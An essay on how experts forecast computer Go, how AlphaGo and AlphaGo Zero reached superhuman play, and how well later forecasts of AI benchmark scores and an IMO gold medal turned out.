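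Ball (2012), in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, regretted how Go programs had improved. He had hoped that people would have to find out how human thinking works before they could make a computer good at Go. Fotland had similarly expected in 2002 that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than chess had. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a counterexample to that idea, at least up to strong amateur level, though not quite as pure a one as Ball first thought. He added a correction after a reader pointed out that the program Zen also contained a good deal of knowledge about Go.

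### The forecasts

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of Go, told the New York Times in July 1997 that a computer might not beat people at the game for a hundred years, "maybe even longer". He reasoned that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. That was probably true, but the weakness of the programs at the time was not evidence of how fast they would improve.

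Three weeks later, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a 60% chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 4% a year, and the cumulative chance would pass 50% in 2014. If the players expected the yearly chance to rise as computers improved, the 50% date would be a few years later. Either way, they came much closer than Hut did in the same summer.

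The same year, the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur player of about that strength, thought their answers too optimistic. He bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. Tromp won the bet in December 2010, beating The Many Faces of Go four games to none, but he lost to Zen three games to one in January 2012. His forecast, made 13 years ahead, was correct with about a year to spare. The bet also showed that people who worked on Go programs could be too optimistic.

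Hsu's 2007 article gave ten years for a machine of world-champion strength. He argued that known ways of skipping branches could keep the Go tree as small as Deep Blue's chess tree, and that a program could reuse much of its work on which stones were safe. Hardware would do the rest. He expected a single modern chip to be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, a machine with 480 such chips to be another 100 times faster, and ten years of progress to add a third factor of 100:

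100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

Hsu was right about the date, but he thought Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players, according to a magazine article quoted in the 2014 blog post *The Mystery of Go*. He was wrong about the method, since AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks.

Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made a different hardware calculation after MoGo's win in 2008. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling its computing power let it beat its former self 63% of the time. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a full stone would take four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in chips. Kim thought MoGo needed about eight stones, so it would be as strong as him in

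8 × 4 = 32 years

or about 2040. Hearn noted that he had assumed no improvement in the algorithm, and guessed that allowing for it would save perhaps a decade. He also said that ten years seemed intuitively reasonable, which turned out to be a much better forecast than his calculation.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extended the trend in Go programs' actual playing strength and found that they would pass the best humans in four years.

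Coulom gave the best-known forecast in spring 2014. His program Crazy Stone had just beaten Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap, and a Wired reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. He answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. That July, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but gave no date.

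The last forecast appears in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, who led the group that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would be before a program was superhuman at Go. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage reported this only after AlphaGo had beaten its first professional, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published when it was made.

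The table compares these dates with March 2016. It leaves out Tromp's bet, which was about beating an amateur.

| Date | Forecaster | Background | Basis | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | Astrophysicist, Go fan | Judgement | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| August 1997 | Foresight Exchange players | Mixed | Betting odds | 60% chance before 2020 | Happened within the period |
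| October 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Built Deep Blue | Hardware calculation | By 2017 | Happened about 1½ years before the limit |
| August 2008 | Hearn | Computer scientist | Extrapolation of hardware only | 2040 | 24 years too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Go programmer | Extrapolation of playing strength | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Spring 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go programmer, introduced MCTS | Judgement | 2024 | 8 years too late |
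| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | Researchers on game-playing programs | Judgement | "Eventually" | No date to check |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling | Researcher on game-playing programs | Judgement | By 2020 | Happened almost 4 years before the limit |

The errors are not strictly comparable. Hsu and Bowling gave upper limits, which are easier to get right than a single date. Coulom was asked about winning without a handicap. AlphaGo had already done that against a weaker professional in October 2015, so by that measure his guess was off by nearly nine years.

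### Where "a decade early" comes from

After AlphaGo's first win, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had not expected it for another ten years or more. Elon Musk made a similar remark, which Tech Insider (2016) repeated. Of the table's post-2011 forecasts, only Coulom's supports this claim. He knew as much about computer Go as anyone, so his opinion deserves weight, but it was one man's guess in answer to a reporter's question. Tech Insider also wrote that "AI experts" in the 1990s had thought Go might take until 2100. Its source was the 1997 New York Times article, where the estimate came from Hut, the astrophysicist.

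Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected. In early 2009, Hearn asked the members of a computer Go mailing list for their estimates for a talk, but he called it "not a very scientific poll". Without a proper survey, nobody can say what the typical expert believed in 2014. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been close to the average, since a reader who commented on *The Mystery of Go* that May suggested the same figure. Another reader predicted that a computer would never do it.

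Brundage argued that people should have trusted the extrapolations over the experts' feelings. Yamashita's extrapolation supports him, because it was closer than any of the judgements that named a single date. But the choice of what to extrapolate mattered more than the decision to extrapolate. Hearn also extrapolated, and he was 24 years out. He counted only faster computers, while Yamashita used the programs' record of playing strength, which also reflected better algorithms.

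Yamashita may also have been lucky in when he did it, as a rough calculation from the handicaps shows. Programs improved by five stones between August 2008 and March 2012, or one stone every 0.72 years. At that rate they would have made up the last four stones in

4 × 0.72 ≈ 2.9 years

which gives early 2015. But they still needed four stones in March 2014. Someone who did the sum then would have found one stone every 1.12 years and a date in late 2018. This relies on a handful of games against different opponents, and the programs ran on anything from laptops to supercomputers, a weakness that computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* admits in its own, larger set of results. Still, it agrees with Brundage's guess that even after the slowdown, an extrapolation would not have given ten years or more. On that basis AlphaGo was perhaps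 two or three years early.

New evidence also appeared after Coulom made his guess. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on records of professional games. It chose its moves without search and beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86% of their games, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. MIT Technology Review's headline was that neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. GNU Go was far weaker than Zen or Crazy Stone, so the headline went well beyond the result, but it appeared more than a year before the match with Lee Sedol. Seven months before Clark and Storkey's result, a commenter on *The Mystery of Go* had asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (training by reward), though he didn't expect the combination to match the best programs.

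Forecasts changed quickly after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. Schaeffer told Scientific American in January 2016 that it might beat the top players "within a year or two", and it did so in less than two months.

Coulom could not easily have foreseen how much effort a large company would put into the problem. Until then, most of the leading programs had one or two developers each. According to Brundage, specialists in game AI who met about a year before AlphaGo's first win generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress if it made a concerted effort. A forecast for Go therefore depended on whether a company would make that effort. Without it, Coulom's estimate of ten years might have been close. Eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, Zen beat a 9-dan professional, Koichi Kobayashi, but with a three-stone handicap in its favor.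 In June, Crazy Stone lost a game without a handicap to a 3-dan professional, according to computer-go.info.

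## How AlphaGo won, and whether it broke the trend

The neural network that beat GNU Go without search was one of two that researchers announced in December 2014. Go programs already used patterns from human games to guess which moves a strong player would consider, and some of the strongest programs guessed the player's actual next move 35 to 39% of the time. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) raised this to 44%, and *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reached 55%. Aja Huang and David Silver, two of the four people who wrote the second paper, worked at DeepMind and became central to AlphaGo.

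Bigger networks did much better. The smallest that Maddison and colleagues tried had three layers, correctly predicted 37.5% of expert moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go. The largest had twelve layers and won 97%. Huang, a 6-dan amateur, correctly predicted about 52% of moves on the same kind of test, so the twelve-layer network could predict experts roughly as well as a strong amateur. But a player who usually finds the expert's move can still miss the one that saves a large group of stones, and the network lost 89% of its games to Pachi, a free program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, when Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move.

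Maddison and colleagues then used the network to guide a tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. Together, the two results put the combined program at very roughly the level of Pachi, which ranked 2 dan on the KGS server, about four ranks below Zen and Crazy Stone. So by the end of 2014, anyone could read about a Go program that combined a deep network with tree search. It was still weaker than the best programs, and it had no quick way of judging who was winning.

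### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) describes AlphaGo. The program has a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates who will win.

The policy network treated the board as a 19-by-19 image, with simple facts attached to each point, such as how long ago somebody played there. It learned from about 28 million positions in 160,000 games by strong players on the KGS Go server. It was trained to predict the human player's next move, much as a language model is trained to predict the next word.

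A network trained like this learns which moves are popular, and those aren't always the ones that win. DeepMind therefore made a copy of it and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure changed each weight w, for every move the copy had played, in proportion to

z × ∂(ln p)/∂w

where p is the probability the copy had given that move, and z is 1 if the copy won the game and −1 if it lost. A win makes all of the winner's moves more likely in future, including the bad ones. But bad moves turn up more often in lost games, so over 1.3 million games their probability falls. This took one day on 50 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do a great many simple calculations at once. The copy then won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, compared with 11% for the network of 2014.

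The value network was the larger novelty, because many researchers had thought nobody could find a useful formula for scoring a Go position. DeepMind first trained it on human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and have the same winner, so the network could recognise the game and recall the result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million games, using the self-trained copy to finish them, and trained the network on one position from each. The error became 0.226 on training games and 0.234 on new ones, so the network now scored unfamiliar positions almost as well as familiar ones.

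AlphaGo's search follows the usual steps of Monte Carlo tree search, with the networks helping at two points. In each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has done so far, P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. If the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.004, and both do equally well, the search will try the first about a hundred times as often. The search therefore spends almost no time on most of the 250 or so legal moves.

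When the search reaches a new position, the value network gives it a score v between −1 and 1. A much simpler policy also plays the game out to the end, with a result z of 1 or −1. This simple policy guesses only 24% of human moves, but it needs two millionths of a second for each, while the policy network needs three thousandths. AlphaGo scores the position as the average of the two:

V = ½v + ½z

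Silver and colleagues tested the parts by removing them, on a single machine with eight GPUs. AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2416 with the quick games alone, 2177 with the value network alone and 2890 with both. A program rated d points above its opponent should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so adding the value network to the quick games, a gain of 474 points, was enough to win about 94% of games against the version without it.

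AlphaGo's search did better with the original policy network, which only imitated people, than with the self-trained copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. They used the copy only to train the value network.

Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, which announced the result, that the policy network could predict human moves 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. This comparison overstates the advance in prediction. The 44% was Clark and Storkey's figure, and DeepMind's own researchers had already reached 55% in 2014. The 57% also came from a larger network that was too slow for useful search. The network AlphaGo played with scored about 55%, so it predicted moves hardly better than the 2014 network. Most of the new strength must have come from the value network,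 the search and the hardware.

### The matches

Before playing any professionals, AlphaGo played 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and Fuego, and won 494. It also won 77% of the games in which Crazy Stone started with four extra stones.

In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in private at DeepMind's London office. DeepMind ran the program across many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0. It also won three of five informal games played at a faster pace. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, but the overall record of 8–2 was less one-sided than the well-known 5–0 score.

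DeepMind announced the win on 27 January 2016. After studying the games, Lee Sedol thought that he could have given the program one or two stones. He was probably right about the version that beat Fan, but the one he played in March was much stronger. DeepMind later rated it almost 600 points higher, a gap of between two and three amateur ranks.

AlphaGo won the match in Seoul 4–1. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Lee won the fourth game after playing an equally unexpected move, to which AlphaGo replied badly.

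### Hardware, data and people

Brundage argued that the win over Fan Hui was somewhat less impressive than the headlines suggested, partly because other Go programs had also started to improve quickly.

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been developing a program called darkforest at Facebook since May 2015. They trained its network to predict the next three moves instead of one. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports that this and other changes improved its predictions by only about two percentage points over the network of 2014, but raised its share of wins against Pachi at 100,000 simulations from 11% to 73%. It held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without search and reached 5 dan with search. It came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016, and would have come first if a time-management bug had not made it lose a game it was winning against Zen. It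 came second that year in the UEC Cup, a Japanese computer Go tournament, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). An experimental version of Zen was briefly ranked at 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks.

These gains would have slightly narrowed AlphaGo's lead by the time DeepMind announced it. They came after the games with Fan Hui, so they don't make AlphaGo's strength in October 2015 any less exceptional for its date.

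Brundage's main argument was about hardware. DeepMind had tested the same program on different machines, giving it two seconds a move. It was rated 2181 with 48 CPUs and one GPU, and 3168 with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. (The version that beat Fan Hui ran on less hardware than the latter and was rated only 28 points lower.) Hardware alone had therefore taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Crazy Stone, on 32 CPUs, was rated 1929, so AlphaGo on the smallest machine was only about one amateur rank ahead of it.

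He drew the more general lesson that the size of a jump can depend on when somebody tries the ideas behind it. If DeepMind had waited ten or twenty years to try the same ideas, better hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in a single step. If it had tried them ten or twenty years earlier, they probably wouldn't have produced a superhuman program at all.

The hardware results also offer a good reply to Brundage, which is that hardware explains much of the difference between the weakest and strongest versions of AlphaGo, but much less of the difference between AlphaGo and its rivals. Adding a second GPU to the single-GPU version raised its rating from 2181 to 2738, while going from two GPUs to eight added only another 152 points. One GPU was probably too few, since it had to run both networks for a search that constantly needed their results. With two, AlphaGo was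 already about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Darkforest, playing at 5 dan, used 44 GPUs and took 13 seconds a move. It had far more GPUs than AlphaGo had on a single machine, but was only about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone.

Brundage also thought that the large collection of KGS games might have given DeepMind an advantage, but he hadn't checked what other programs trained on. This is the weakest part of his case, because the games were public and Tian and Zhu used them too.

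Brundage's argument about staffing was stronger. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on darkforest and on most earlier programs. Several of them, including Silver and Huang, had spent years on computer Go. Brundage argued that when a large group of experts works on a problem with a great deal of computing power, people should expect progress, and shouldn't judge the result against a trend set by hobbyists and small academic teams. He thought it would have been more surprising if DeepMind had simply applied its existing program for Atari video games to Go.

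He also forecast the result of the match. He extended the relation between hardware and rating from two seconds a move to about five minutes, closer to what AlphaGo would have in Seoul, and got a rating of around 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's. Since DeepMind was also improving the program in other ways, he gave it a very good chance of winning. He made the forecast one day ahead, but from figures that had been public since January.

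### AlphaGo Zero

Brundage had said that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind tried to do without them. DeepMind tried this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program only the rules of Go and a network with random weights (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

AlphaGo Zero has one network that produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win, and it doesn't play quick games to the end. It learns from its own search. In each position the program runs a tree search guided by the network, and the search usually picks better moves than the network would by itself. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its probabilities p come closer to the search's choices π, and its estimate v comes closer to the actual result z. For each position it reduces

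(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where the sum runs over all the moves, along with a small penalty on large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better choices to learn from.

The program began by playing at random. After three hours it was trying greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later favored some that nobody had known. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that human players pick up almost at once.

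For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. So human games weren't necessary, at least by 2017, and they seem to have eventually limited how well the program played.

The evidence on hardware is mixed. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's custom chips for neural networks, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. The researchers estimated that a newer network design was worth over 600 Elo points, and that merging the two networks into one was worth about another 600. These are improvements in method, and they are larger than most of what DeepMind had gained by adding machines. But AlphaGo Zero needed enormous computing power to learn. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200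 moves, playing them one after another would take

4.9 million × 200 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 12 years

so DeepMind must have been running something like 1,500 games at once. A small team with the same idea couldn't have done that in 2017, or not nearly so fast.

### Was it a jump?

Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI. He writes that an earlier system might have 19 of the 20 ideas that a later one needs and still not be 95% as capable. If AI develops this way, people could see each idea appear and still be unprepared for the system that combines them.

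The tests with parts removed partly support him. Tree search, move prediction and learning from self-play were all older than AlphaGo, and adding the value network to the other parts raised the program's rating by 474 points. Whether this broke the trend depends on how fast Go programs were improving before AlphaGo. The data are thin, but they allow a rough estimate of how many years of earlier progress the advance equalled, which is the measure AI Impacts uses.

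Zen rose from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 6 dan in 2015. Silver and colleagues equate one of these ranks with about 230 Elo points, which gives

5 × 230 / 6 ≈ 190 points a year

But Zen was already 5 dan at the start of 2012, so over the last four years it gained only one rank, or about 60 points a year. The table shows how far each version of AlphaGo was above Crazy Stone's rating of 1929. Since DeepMind tested AlphaGo against current versions of its rivals, there is no waiting time to subtract.

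| Hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at 190 points a year | Years of progress at 60 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 | 252 | 1 | 4 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 | 809 | 4 | 13 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 | 961 | 5 | 16 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs (beat Fan Hui) | 3140 | 1,211 | 6 | 20 |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 | 1,239 | 7 | 21 |

No version of AlphaGo passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at the faster rate, but all except the cheapest pass it at the slower rate. The faster rate is probably the better guide, because it covers six years, while the slower one depends on a single change of rank. At the faster rate, AlphaGo was about six years ahead of the trend when it beat Fan Hui.

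Six years may overstate how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. Handicap games against professionals suggested that it was only two or three years early. Games between programs can exaggerate a difference in strength, because a program with a particular weakness may lose to a better one in the same way every time. There are too few games between the older programs and professionals to settle the matter, but it is fairly safe to say that AlphaGo was a few years ahead, not close to a century.

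AlphaGo seems to have begun a period of faster progress rather than made a single jump. Before it, computer Go had been improving by one or two hundred points a year. DeepMind rated the version that beat Fan at 3144, the one that beat Lee at 3739, Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017, at 4858, and AlphaGo Zero at 5185. That is a gain of about 2,000 points in two years, or five times the old rate. The highest ratings may be inflated because they come from games between versions of AlphaGo, but AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, and nobody disputes that the improvement was very fast.

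AlphaGo's jump fits Christiano's distinction between a neglected problem and an industry quite well, since only small teams had worked on computer Go before. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that the outside world still got very little warning, whatever the reason for the jump. That would matter if a company could make a similar jump in general intelligence. But several large companies are already spending as much as they can on general intelligence, so it is no longer a neglected problem.

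Issawiki raises the question of whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind, and the answer would help to decide between them. The company's program of December 2014 was at roughly Pachi's level, which Silver and colleagues later rated at about 1300. Ten months after that December, AlphaGo was at 3140. DeepMind hasn't published its ratings for the months between, or said how many designs it tried and abandoned. If the rating rose a little with each design, DeepMind's engineers could have seen the win coming for months. If most of the gain came when they first added the value network, even they might have been surprised. Issawiki adds that a jump of either kind wouldn't much trouble the economist Robin Hanson, since a program that plays Go needs to be good at only one thing. He compares general ability to a city, which has to do many things well and so can't improve all at once.

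### What kind of accident it was

DeepMind built AlphaGo on purpose. Silver and Hassabis called Go an "irresistible challenge", and DeepMind gave the project a large team and a great deal of Google's computing power. The 2014 paper had already stated the goal of building a strong Go program and had tried the basic combination of a network with a tree search.

AlphaGo's success was unplanned only in its details. The team could not have been sure beforehand that a network could learn to score positions. It also had to find out by experiment that averaging the value network's score with the results of quick simulated games worked better than using either alone, and that the weaker policy network guided the search better than the stronger one. Nobody could explain why the finished program preferred one move to another the way a programmer could with an older program. But the researchers knew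 what each part was for and could remove it and measure the loss, so they understood their program much better than Charles Goodyear understood rubber when he discovered vulcanization.

DeepMind also recognised AlphaGo's strength. It had a rating for every version and tested the program against a professional as soon as it seemed ready. Other people didn't hear about the result for three and a half months because DeepMind kept it secret.

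The word "unforeseen" does fit, but only for some people. Rémi Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, and his forecast was off by eight years or more, while Michael Bowling and Hiroshi Yamashita came much closer. People inside DeepMind had the best information, and by early 2016 they seemed confident. Lee Sedol had only the October games to go on, and he said before the match that he was confident he could win.

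## Whether AI forecasts are usually too late

The people who misjudged when computers would master Go mostly expected it too late, but the most famous forecasts about AI in general were far too early. In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics admired. Deep Blue didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, which they still can't, 41 years after that deadline.

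By 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig could measure how far chess programs still had to go, which Simon and Newell could not. In their textbook that year, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the champion's level in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount this in *Forecasting AI Progress* and suggest that most other AI forecasts did badly because their targets, such as machine intelligence in general, were much vaguer than a chess rating. That is plausible, but Russell and Norvig also had an easier job because they were looking only two years ahead.

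Companies predicted self-driving cars too early, even though the target was fairly clear. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals carrying passengers in 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. In 2019 Musk promised a million driverless Tesla taxis the following year, but Tesla didn't start a taxi service until June 2025, when it opened a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. Waymo, Google's sister company, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix. Companies that need investors and customers have a reason to name early dates, so these forecasts are poor evidence of what experts with no financial stake believed.

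### Steinhardt's contest

In recent years, the usual complaint has been that AI forecasts are too late. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up in August 2021.

Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through the company Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. They predicted the best score any AI would have on each of four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third test involves recognising what happens in short videos, and the fourth uses pictures altered slightly to fool the network.

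Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. They had forecast a little over 50% for 2025, so that score came three years early. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were far out in the tails of their forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly.

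These forecasters don't seem to have been careless. Steinhardt had thought their predictions for MATH surprisingly high, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted lower scores. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

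The forecasters' error on MATH depended on the timing of one publication, however. On the day the question closed, Google published a system that scored 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been nearly six points too high, and people would remember them as slightly too optimistic.

The size of the error is also misleading, because a record score can't fall. When the record is 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% can be at most 5.8 points too high, but it can be 87 points too low. So even forecasters who are too high as often as they are too low will tend to make their biggest errors by forecasting too low. A fairer test is how much probability they gave to the actual result, and the Hypermind forecasters fail that test on both MATH and MMLU.

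Other forecasters did much better the next year. Steinhardt entered his own predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Metaculus's community forecast did about as well. But Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low, although its forecasters had a month more information than Steinhardt did. These results cover only two questions, but they suggest that people who had paid attention to the first surprise could correct for it within a year.

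### A larger tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The participants had given these probabilities to what later happened in AI:

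| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them, by the experts' own odds, would have been

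0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002

or one in 500. By the superforecasters' odds it would have been about one in 32,000. But the outcomes weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. If they had been certain to stand or fall together as far as the odds allowed, the chance of all four would have been the chance of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figure is somewhere in between. The experts could have been fairly unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

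The participants underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in some other technologies, so a general habit of underestimating progress doesn't explain their AI forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

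Expertise did not help much overall either. Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened.

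| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
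| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The errors in test scores go both ways, and most are small. But these were unusual forecasters. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of this was the survey's fault, because the starting figure relied on an old number for OpenAI. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, and the highest growth rate that many respondents had in mind, they would have forecast

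$6.4 billion × 3 = $19.2 billion

which is still far too low. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the test scores than those who expected them later.

More representative experts still seem to guess low. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts since 2025. One wave covered the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a programming test that medallists from programming contests helped to create. The best model scored 0% on those problems when the test was created. Based on recent scores, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

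Fast progress doesn't always mean that forecasts were wrong, though. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems. A rise like that would startle most people, but it counts only against forecasters who predicted a lower score. AI Digest's respondents almost exactly predicted how much scores on FrontierMath as a whole would rise during 2025.

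Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she wrote that by early March her forecast for the length of software task that an AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. Her forecast for Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of tests, has held up better. She expected the index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, close to its existing trend, and it stood at 167 in September.

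There is fairly good evidence that forecasts of AI test scores have tended to be too low. The largest errors came in 2021 and 2022, from people who either had almost no past trend to extend or didn't extend it far enough. Forecasters who follow AI closely have since made much smaller errors, and some of their forecasts have been too high.

### The odds on a gold medal

A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, is easier for people outside the field to recognise as an achievement than a ten-point rise in a test score. Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about how regular AI progress would be, and they looked for an event to which they would assign different odds. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above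 16%.

In July 2025 Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had announced the same result for its own system two days earlier. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42 by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025). Christiano accepted that he had lost.

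He had also worked out beforehand how much this should count for. If one person gives an event twice the probability that another does, and it happens, the first person gains

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

of credit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

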